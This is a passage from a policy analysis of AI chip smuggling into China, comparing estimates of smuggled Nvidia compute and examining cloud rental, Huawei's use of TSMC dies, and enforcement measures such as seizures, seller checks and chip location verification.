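Epoch gave the diversion side more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. Even so, the combined median was 660,000, closer to the other side's 700,000 than to the diversion side's 530,000. This happened because Epoch drew one total from each side, took a weighted average, and repeated this throughout the simulation.

Suppose, for example, that each side gives 300,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million with equal probability, so both medians are 500,000. Drawing once from each side and taking a simple average gives nine equally likely results, with a median of 900,000. The median rises because one high draw is enough to pull the average up, and two draws are more likely than one to include a high draw. Epoch mentions this effect and says it also narrows the interval.

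The narrower interval is harder to defend than the higher median, because averaging two estimates reduces error only to the extent that their errors are independent. Both of Epoch's estimates depend on what reporters and prosecutors found. If Epoch had instead drawn each total from one estimate or the other, the median would have been between 530,000 and 700,000, and the lower end of the interval would have been between 180,000 and 230,000 instead of 290,000.

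This affects Epoch's claim that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 H100e. The combined interval supports that claim, but the diversion-side estimate alone does not, because a lognormal curve fitted to its median and lower end leaves roughly a one in five chance of a total below 300,000.

### Why the agreement between estimates is weak evidence

Two other estimates are close to Epoch's. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from the low tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. In the spring of 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that 452,000 H100e had been smuggled through 2025. The table gives all three in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

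| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (17,500–780,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is Grunewald and Fist's median, with every chip counted as one H100. Epoch's conversion of the same estimate counts about a third of the chips as weaker A100s, so the first row is lower. The first column therefore contains only two estimates, and the resale half of Epoch's own estimate uses the vendor numbers that Grunewald and Fist derived from the Wall Street Journal's count.

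ChinaTalk ran its own simulation for 2025, but it used the same news as Epoch. Both used the Financial Times' estimate of $1 billion for three months of 2025, which, according to the Indian magazine Swarajya, came from dozens of sales contracts and interviews with people who knew about the deals. Both also used the Supermicro indictment, which is part of the reason both totals for 2025 are large. After news of the indictment broke, ChinaTalk's author raised the lower limit on smuggling, which increased the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

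The teams also communicated with each other. Epoch thanked Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's author, Aqib Zakaria, for comments on its work. Seeking comments is good practice and probably improved the estimate, but it makes agreement between the teams less surprising.

Reusing these numbers may create more circularity. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch's public data on who owns the world's AI chips have included its smuggling estimate since 30 April 2026. If an analyst finds that China's total in those data leaves room for 660,000 smuggled H100e, that doesn't confirm the estimate, because the total already includes it.

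ChinaTalk's total had one independent check. A colleague of Zakaria's estimated China's computing power from what its AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also got roughly 2.8 million H100e. But smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of ChinaTalk's total, which has a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The amount smuggled could be close to zero or double ChinaTalk's figure, and the two estimates would still be consistent.

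ChinaTalk's range for the two years combined is also too wide to be a 90% interval, unless the errors for 2024 and 2025 always go in the same direction. Zakaria added the two years' low ends to get 193,500 and their high ends to get 1,345,000, but both years are unlikely to be at the same extreme. This method is cruder than Epoch's, though it errs by overstating the uncertainty.

Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. For 2024 and 2025 combined, Epoch estimates about 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing power, because it thinks that B200s and similar models made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. The same assumption explains much of the apparent growth in smuggled computing power. Epoch's estimate in H100e triples from 2024 to 2025, while its estimate of the number of chips rises by two-thirds, from 169,000 to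 280,000.

### What nobody knows about detection

Catching a smuggler reveals more smuggling than stopping a shipment does. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). It later intercepted another shipment worth US$12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together, the two shipments were worth about a twentieth of what the Supermicro defendants allegedly sent to China in a few weeks. Investigators who obtain a smuggler's messages and invoices can trace years of earlier deals, so Epoch assumes a much higher rate of detection than customs could achieve by inspecting shipments.

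Epoch had no data from which to calculate the detection rate for chip smuggling, so it used the rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) as reference points. It thinks these crimes are closer to chip smuggling than the drug trade is, because they involve financial deception. That reasoning seems right, if limited, since the known smuggling schemes depended on false statements to suppliers.

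But the comparison is seriously limited, because a tax authority can audit a random sample of taxpayers to find out how much its ordinary enforcement misses. Nobody has done this for the companies that buy Nvidia servers, so nobody knows how many of those that haven't drawn suspicion are smuggling.

A detection rate for offenders may also be the wrong kind of rate, because it counts smugglers rather than chips. Suppose there are ten smugglers, one of whom moves 90,000 chips while the other nine move 1,000 each. If investigators find only the largest, they have detected 10% of the smugglers but 91% of the chips. Dividing 90,000 by 10% would give an estimate of 900,000 chips, when the true total is 99,000. Epoch's list is as lopsided as this example, and large schemes probably attract more attention. One broker told The Information that his order of 2,400 H100s was big enough to trigger a mandatory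 inspection by Nvidia.

But that inspection didn't stop the sale. In Grunewald and Fist's retelling, the broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips until the risk of a visit had passed, then shipped them to China. Large orders can therefore get through if the smuggler prepares for scrutiny.

The delay before schemes come to light has the opposite effect. Prosecutors charged the first Supermicro defendants almost two and a half years after the scheme allegedly began. Epoch published a month after those charges, when many schemes from 2025 would still have been under investigation or undetected. By then, a smaller share of 2025's smuggling had probably come to light than eventually will.

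The concentration of the known cases suggests that more than 25% of smuggled chips are detected, but the delay suggests a lower share. An honest range therefore has to be about as wide as Epoch's, and quoting 660,000 without the interval leaves out the most important part of the estimate.

Past forecasts are another reason for modesty. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the smuggling as happening "to a limited extent". In October 2023 Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was eleven times as high. They also thought there was only about a 20% chance that setting up real cloud companies to buy in bulk had been a major smuggling route in 2024. Most of the volume on Epoch's list now comes from two alleged schemes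 that look rather like this, although much of the Supermicro traffic was in 2025.

### What changed in late 2026

The largest new allegation concerns Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* reports that she helped arrange shipments of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Grunewald, citing the same article, reports that the companies involved moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Most were H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, so the total would also be about 240,000 H100e.

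That would nearly double Epoch's list, but it is the least well-supported large number so far. It comes from two people who know her, and Grunewald says it is unclear how much the shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026), a summary of a South Korean broadcast about the affair, describes a network that supplied either chips or access to them, but does not establish how many chips physically reached China. Some of the 240,000 may be in Malaysia and used remotely by Chinese customers.

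Even if every chip were real and new, the discovery's effect on the total would be uncertain. Adding 240,000 H100e to the list and keeping the detection rate at 25% raises the simple estimate from 900,000 to about 1.7 million. But the network may have been part of the hidden smuggling that Epoch had already allowed for, in which case the total stays at 900,000 and the detection rate is 46%. The truth is probably in between, because a big new case is evidence both that there was more smuggling than people thought and that less of it is still hidden. The formula doesn't determine how much weight to give each explanation.

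The news about Megaspeed's missing chips mostly supports a lower smuggling estimate. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has visited more of the company's warehouses and that Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips. If so, Megaspeed's entry should be close to zero, and the mid-range calculation falls from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers, and Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in the extra warehouses. These are good reasons to keep Epoch's range for Megaspeed until someone other than Nvidia has checked.

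Nvidia disputes the importance of smuggling more than any particular estimate of it. The company called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after banned chips turned up in the network of a state-owned Chinese company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch's median estimate is compatible with that description as a share of the world's AI computing power, but not as a share of China's.

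The most useful new evidence comes from customs data, because it doesn't depend on brokers, leaks or prosecutors. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch compares what the two countries recorded about the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. Smuggling would produce this gap, because an exporter has to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials, but an importer who declares it and pays the duty can resell the chips legally in China.

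Innocent explanations could account for part of the gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries where they are going next, so a server that travels from Malaysia to China through Singapore can appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia but in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

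If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent between 110,000 H100e (at $30,000 per H100) and 180,000 (at the prices in Epoch's Supermicro entry). That would cover only chips that came from one country and were declared honestly on arrival. A gap this large is hard to reconcile with a total for China in the tens of thousands. It is as consistent with 400,000 as with 900,000, so it supports the scale of Epoch's estimate of 660,000 without making it more precise.

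## What can Chinese firms get without smuggling a finished chip?

Chinese firms have two large sources of computing power that counts of smuggled chips leave out. A Chinese company can rent restricted chips that stay in another country, and until November 2026 American export rules did little to prevent this. A Chinese chip designer can also obtain the main parts of an AI chip, the processor and its memory, and assemble them in China. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has done this on a large scale, and American officials believe it got many of the processors by deception.

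### Who rents, and where

A Chinese company can rent AI chips abroad by signing a contract with a cloud firm in, for example, Malaysia or Japan, either directly or through a foreign subsidiary. The company's engineers log in from China, upload their data and code, run the training job and download the finished model.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two deals of known size. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Tencent's deal was legal and, at 2.5 H100e per chip, comes to about 37,500 H100e, more than a quarter of what Epoch AI attributes to the alleged Supermicro scheme.

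Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. According to TechSpot, Chinese companies have steadily moved training abroad since April 2025, when US restrictions stopped them buying the H20, a weakened chip. The restrictions gave them a reason to rent much better chips there.

ByteDance is probably the biggest Chinese renter of AI chips. It has access to B200s through a Malaysian cloud firm, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. It also rents inside the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, that ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026, with a range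 of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of those chips may have nothing to do with Chinese AI models, because ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business.

### How much they rent

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can remotely use computing power equivalent to about 1 million H100 chips, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than twice its estimate for smuggling. ChinaTalk set a range for each known cluster, added the ranges up, and multiplied the result by a factor to account for clusters that nobody has found. Like Epoch's detection rate for smuggling, that factor is largely a guess. The four major American cloud companies would not say how much of their computing power serves Chinese customers.

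*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) instead estimates upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power leaves 16 million, and removing what cloud firms have set aside for American AI labs leaves 11 million. Further deductions leave about 9 million. This is all the capacity that anyone could rent, so it is a very loose limit on Chinese use. The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably near it.

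The ByteDance estimate provides a rough check on the total for China's remote access. The Center for Technology and Statecraft thinks that data centres in the United States supply about 13% of that access, and that ByteDance accounts for most of this share. ByteDance's estimated 60,000 Blackwells are about 150,000 H100e. If they made up the whole 13%, the total would be about 1.15 million H100e, and other Chinese tenants in the United States would raise it somewhat. The check is weak, because the ByteDance figure could be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction, and all three groups rely on much the same reporting. Still, about a million H100e is a reasonable working figure, and it would mean that China gets more computing power from renting than from smuggling.

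### What the law now allows

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 300 B200s, and the B200s would fit in fewer than 40 eight-chip servers. INF Tech's cluster was more than seven times the threshold.

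The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites that function as one. It also covers later changes of use, so a Malaysian operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before giving Chinese customers more than the threshold.

The rule has two large gaps. One is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos for a TikTok user or products for an online shopper. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But the chips used to rank videos can also train a chatbot, and ByteDance does both. Enforcers must therefore find out what a customer is running, which is harder than identifying the customer.

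The other gap is inside the United States. BIS regulates exports, and a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia is not exported, even when, as Tan notes, the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. A Chinese company's subsidiary can therefore own Blackwells in Virginia without a licence, but would need one to own them in Malaysia. In May 2026 Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones, and the November rule has created that incentive.

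Closing the American gap would probably take an act of Congress. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export control law to remote use of controlled chips, wherever the chips are. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, after a 51–0 committee vote, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January. The act would allow BIS to restrict renting but not require it to.

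A milder proposal is the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This would help when a provider is worried about a customer, but providers could ignore the scheme if they would rather keep the customer.

### Rented chips and owned chips

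For training a model, renting chips abroad is about as good as owning them. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but that traffic stays inside the data centre. Only the training data, the engineers' commands and the finished model have to cross the connection to China, where a short delay hardly matters. Rogelberg reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between remote use and physical possession.

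ChinaTalk is more doubtful and says delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using their rented computing power for large-scale training. Delays are a good reason to doubt that these companies could combine a million H100e across several countries into one machine, but a poor reason to doubt that 15,000 B200s in one place can train a model. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a greater obstacle. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips on site, but training and most intelligence analysis do not.

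Whether a Chinese firm buys chips or rents them through the cloud affects how much control the American government has afterwards. Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that once an ordinary chip has been exported, the government cannot see who uses it or switch it off. A cloud provider can stop serving a customer at any time, and it already measures each customer's use for billing. An unusually large bill is a sign that someone may be training an advanced model.

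Cloud providers can monitor how customers use rented chips and shut off access, but these controls help only if somebody uses them. Providers generally say that they don't monitor what customers run. A customer can also hide behind a shell company or divide its work among several providers. Shutting off access doesn't undo completed training, because the customer keeps the finished model.

### The case for leaving remote access open

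Heim and Egan used these differences to argue against a general ban. They recommended that cloud providers verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, and that the government bar only customers on its blacklists. If Chinese models later became dangerous, officials could quickly cut off everyone else. Tan adds that renting may let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, since the agencies can lawfully collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers.

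Nvidia's chip sales and cloud companies' rental income are also at stake, and foreign operators who find American rules too burdensome might eventually buy Chinese chips instead. Beijing could retaliate. It restricted exports of rare earths after an expansion of American controls in 2025, and China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American defence companies need.

Opponents reply that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip and allow a rental that serves the same purpose. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to close loopholes that China "has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Renting also weakens America's bargaining position in trade talks, because an offer to license H200s is worth less to Beijing while Chinese companies can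 use Blackwells in Malaysia.

The argument from visibility is strongest for data centres in the United States, where American agencies have the most legal power, but Chinese companies do only about 13% of their renting there. Tan suspects that they prefer other countries because American agencies have less power there. A Malaysian or Japanese provider may know a lot about its Chinese customers, but it has no general duty to tell the US government.

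The American government also never built the system of customer checks that Heim and Egan relied on in their case for leaving chip rental open. The Biden administration proposed one in January 2024, and ChinaTalk was still calling for something like it in the spring of 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was still trying to work out how Chinese companies rented chips that August, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The United States therefore left rental open for years without getting much of the information that was supposed to justify doing so.

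### Processors that TSMC made for Huawei

The processor in an AI chip starts as a die, a small rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer. American rules have barred TSMC from making Huawei's designs since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the American government, which blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

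Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million chips. CSIS reported that about three-quarters of the 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave 750,000. In ChinaTalk's data, a 910C equals about 0.77 H100e, so the 2 million dies could supply around 580,000 H100e. Epoch's median estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China is slightly higher, at 660,000 H100e.

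An exporter can look up whether a server full of H100s needs a licence, because the server has a model name and a known performance. But TSMC was making bare dies, rather than finished chips, to a customer's design, and it relied on that customer to say what the dies were and who would use them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which requires a factory to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. Front companies, which previously mainly had to tell a plausible story, must now overcome this presumption. A later BIS notice (2026) lists three ways to rebut the presumption, which involve approved designers, authorised designers or approved packaging companies. The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers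 in, or owned from, certain countries.

### Stockpiled memory

Huawei's dies are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the company could buy legally for years. BIS first controlled HBM in December 2024 and gave companies until the end of that month to comply with some of the new requirements (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks before the ban. At eight stacks per 910C, that is enough for about 1.6 million chips, more than Huawei could make with its TSMC dies.

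SemiAnalysis also described a way around the ban. The rules restricted HBM sold on its own but allowed exports of weak chips with HBM attached. Suppliers could therefore attach HBM to a cheap processor with solder that melted easily, and the buyer in China could remove the memory and use it in an AI chip.

However, both stocks are finite, and Huawei uses them up as it builds chips. A company that rents chips can move to newer ones whenever its provider installs them.

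### Counting each chip once

Anyone adding these sources together has to decide where each chip belongs.

| Item | Where to count it |
|---|---|
| A B200 in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents | Remote access |
| The same B200 after someone secretly ships it to Shenzhen | Smuggled chips, and no longer remote access |
| A Huawei chip containing TSMC dies | China's own chip output |
| A memory stack in a Huawei warehouse | Nowhere, until it is part of a chip |

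It is easy to count the same Megaspeed chip as both rented and smuggled. An analyst who treats all 136,000 chips the company imported as rented to Chinese customers, and also adds the 50,000 missing ones to the smuggling total, would get 186,000 chips because the missing ones are counted twice.

ChinaTalk lists 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs as homegrown computing power. Those chips would need 1.9 million dies, about as many as TSMC is said to have made for Huawei. Chinese factories made some of Huawei's dies too, so the overlap isn't complete, but a large part of China's "homegrown" total probably came from Taiwan. Adding the TSMC dies as a separate source would count them twice, while leaving them under domestic production makes China's factories look more capable than they are.

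## Can enforcement keep diversion small?

Smugglers will continue as long as the trade is profitable. Authorities can reduce the profits by seizing chips in transit, and can deter the people involved with the threat of prison or of losing their suppliers. The amount of enforcement needed depends on the difference between what smugglers pay for chips and what they charge Chinese buyers.

### What a smuggler can afford to lose

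Press reports give both the purchase price and the resale price for two deals. One broker reportedly paid $180 million and resold the goods for $230 million. Another reportedly paid $50 million and resold the goods for $103 million. A Shenzhen vendor quoted the New York Times that same price in 2024 for a delivery of more than 2,000 chips.

Suppose a smuggler makes the same deal many times and the authorities seize some of the shipments. The smuggler has paid for all of them but collects money only for those that arrive. The trade breaks even when:

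share seized = 1 − cost ÷ resale price

| Deal | Cost | Resale price | Markup | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First broker | $180 million | $230 million | 28% | 22% |
| Second broker | $50 million | $103 million | 106% | 51% |
| B200 servers, mid-2025 | 100 | 150 | 50% | 33% |

The last row uses the price premium that the Financial Times found in July 2025, almost a year and a half ago, with the American price set at 100. Since then, the November 2026 rule has made renting abroad harder and Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed H200s to China. Both changes should have pushed the premium up, though better Chinese chips would push it down.

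The break-even shares are too high because they leave out freight, warehouses, bribes and interest. If those costs came to 10% of the first broker's purchase price, the break-even share would fall from 22% to 14%.

Even 14% is far more than the authorities are known to have seized. Malaysia's two seizures in 2026 were worth about $25 million. In the Texas case, perhaps $100 million worth of the chips that Hao Global tried to export never reached China. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 280,000 smuggled chips, worth more than $8 billion at $30,000 each. The known seizures come to about 1.5% of that, and to less than 4% if the true flow was at the bottom of Epoch's range.

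The trade wouldn't stop at a fixed seizure rate either, since smugglers can raise their prices. If the authorities seized 40% of shipments, the first broker would have to charge $300 million instead of $230 million to avoid a loss. Some Chinese buyers would pay that and others would give up. Seizures therefore act like a tax on smuggled chips, and their effect on the volume depends on how many buyers the higher price drives away.

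### Prison, fines and lost suppliers

American law allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation of the export rules. The fine is small next to the first broker's $50 million profit, but the civil penalty can be up to twice the value of the transaction, or $360 million on a $180 million purchase. Even if every shipment arrived, a one in seven chance of paying that penalty would, on average, cancel out the broker's profit.

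But a front company can close before anyone collects a penalty, and defendants can flee. Chang, one of the three people first charged in the Supermicro case, is a fugitive, and so is Shao, whom prosecutors added in December 2026. The threat of punishment works best on people with careers and property in the United States or a cooperating country. Smugglers often need such people because someone has to place an order that an American server maker will accept.

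Punishment also comes late. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer supplier, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million in servers to China in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). If the charges are true, Chinese customers had been using the chips for about two years before the arrest.

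Nvidia's no-sell list did not keep its chips from Megaspeed, even though losing a supplier should hurt a smuggler more, since it ends every future deal. *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that, according to American authorities, Nvidia ended sales to the company in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that. Some of these may have been earlier orders or sales by other firms.

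### What sellers check

Before a sale, a seller is supposed to establish who the buyer is, who will use the chips and where. Nvidia's review of Megaspeed shows that these checks can be minimal. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told two House committees in December 2026 that the review found no red flags. A committee aide had just said that Megaspeed had no reported revenue and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

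Megaspeed later refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian sites for compliance checks. Teter then had Megaspeed put on the no-sell list, but Nvidia did not tell the American government. A refused inspection is one of the clearest warnings a seller can get, and the government has powers to follow it up that Nvidia lacks. The Commerce Department was already looking into Megaspeed, so the information would have been useful.

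Nvidia now also requires neoclouds, the newer cloud firms that rent out AI chips, to hand over lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs, and it can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Faisal (2026) reports this in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing The Information, and Nvidia has not published the requirements. They help Nvidia allocate scarce chips, whether or not they reduce smuggling.

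Asking a buyer about its data centre is still a good test, because a false name is much easier to produce than a building with a power supply. A seller who had asked Company-1 where it would get more than 100 megawatts for its servers would have had good reason to stop the sale.

These checks also burden honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, says customers who had already passed screening now face "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He supports the aim but worries that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

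### What BIS can inspect

BIS can visit a buyer after delivery to check whether the chips are there, but it has few people to do this. In 2024, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Federal spending on enforcing export controls for all types of goods was $122 million in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), an opinion article by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Burnham compares that with the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. The shortage of inspectors is a stronger complaint than this comparison, which doesn't prove much because one seized phone can expose a billion-dollar scheme.

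Better inspections need not take many more people. The replicas in the Supermicro case could fool only inspectors who did not switch the machines on, and inspectors need to switch on only a sample. Court records from recent prosecutions mention an inspection involving 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If one in ten of those servers were a non-working replica, an inspector who switched on 30 chosen at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

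Political influence may also weaken enforcement. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigators in August 2025, citing permission from the under secretary who runs BIS. The department says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The officials' account is unproven. Even if it is false, BIS is investigating companies while deciding whether to license their sales to China, which puts it in an awkward position.

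Because export law doesn't cover sales inside the United States, Burnham also wants Congress to require closer scrutiny of customers at the point of sale. That would help in cases like the Texas one, where the goods started in America, but it would help less with servers that a company orders for delivery to Asia.

### The law in transit countries

American agents can't raid a warehouse in Malaysia or arrest a broker in Singapore. They depend on local law, and each country on the route treats the trade differently.

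Malaysia has gone further than Singapore, which punishes only lying to the supplier. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips to give the government at least 30 days' notice and obtain a permit. Shipping the chips without notice is therefore an offence in Malaysia, regardless of what the supplier knew. Enforcement still depends on customs officers noticing servers declared as something else.

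Taiwan runs its own licensing system for strategic technology, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chip maker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese exporters now need permission to supply either company. The list does little to stop sales to buyers who aren't on it, and the alleged Supermicro shipments went from Taiwan to a customer in Southeast Asia.

### How a chip can show where it is

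Location verification would let officials check a chip without visiting it. The most discussed method times a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message over the internet, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,600 kilometres away and would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 kilometres, which still rules out Shenzhen.

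A slow reply proves much less, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected building in Kuala Lumpur. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be. Several servers in different places narrow the area, because the chip must be inside every server's circle.

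The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of signal delay. This accuracy is easily enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

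The server also has to identify the responding chip through attestation, in which the chip signs a report about itself with a secret key. An empty server case can't produce that signature, so attestation would expose the replicas allegedly used to deceive Supermicro's auditors. But attestation alone doesn't establish where the chip is.

All these checks leave gaps. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no signal, so a missing signal is a reason to visit but doesn't prove a crime. An audit shows only where chips were on the day it took place. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. None of the methods show who is using a chip, so they can't detect a Chinese company renting B200s that are where they should be.

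False alarms could be a bigger practical problem than clever smugglers. If a million exported chips had to report and 1% failed to for innocent reasons, BIS would have 10,000 chips to investigate, in at least 1,250 servers. It would need to sort them by size and location before sending anyone to check.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a system of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. Introduced in 2025, it is free software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips and confirm their identity and location. It uses server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, which had until then been voluntary, so that BIS can audit their chips.

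Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, little more than 1% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Coverage will grow, but Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to an operator that refuses. Voltgrid News reports that the attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That leaves out the H100 and H200, which make up most of the 240,000 chips in the latest allegations about Alice Huang's network.

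Nvidia can enforce the rule by withholding new chips, and chips are scarce enough for this to matter. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval. Losing access to new chips matters less to a front company that needs only one large delivery.

### The Chip Security Act

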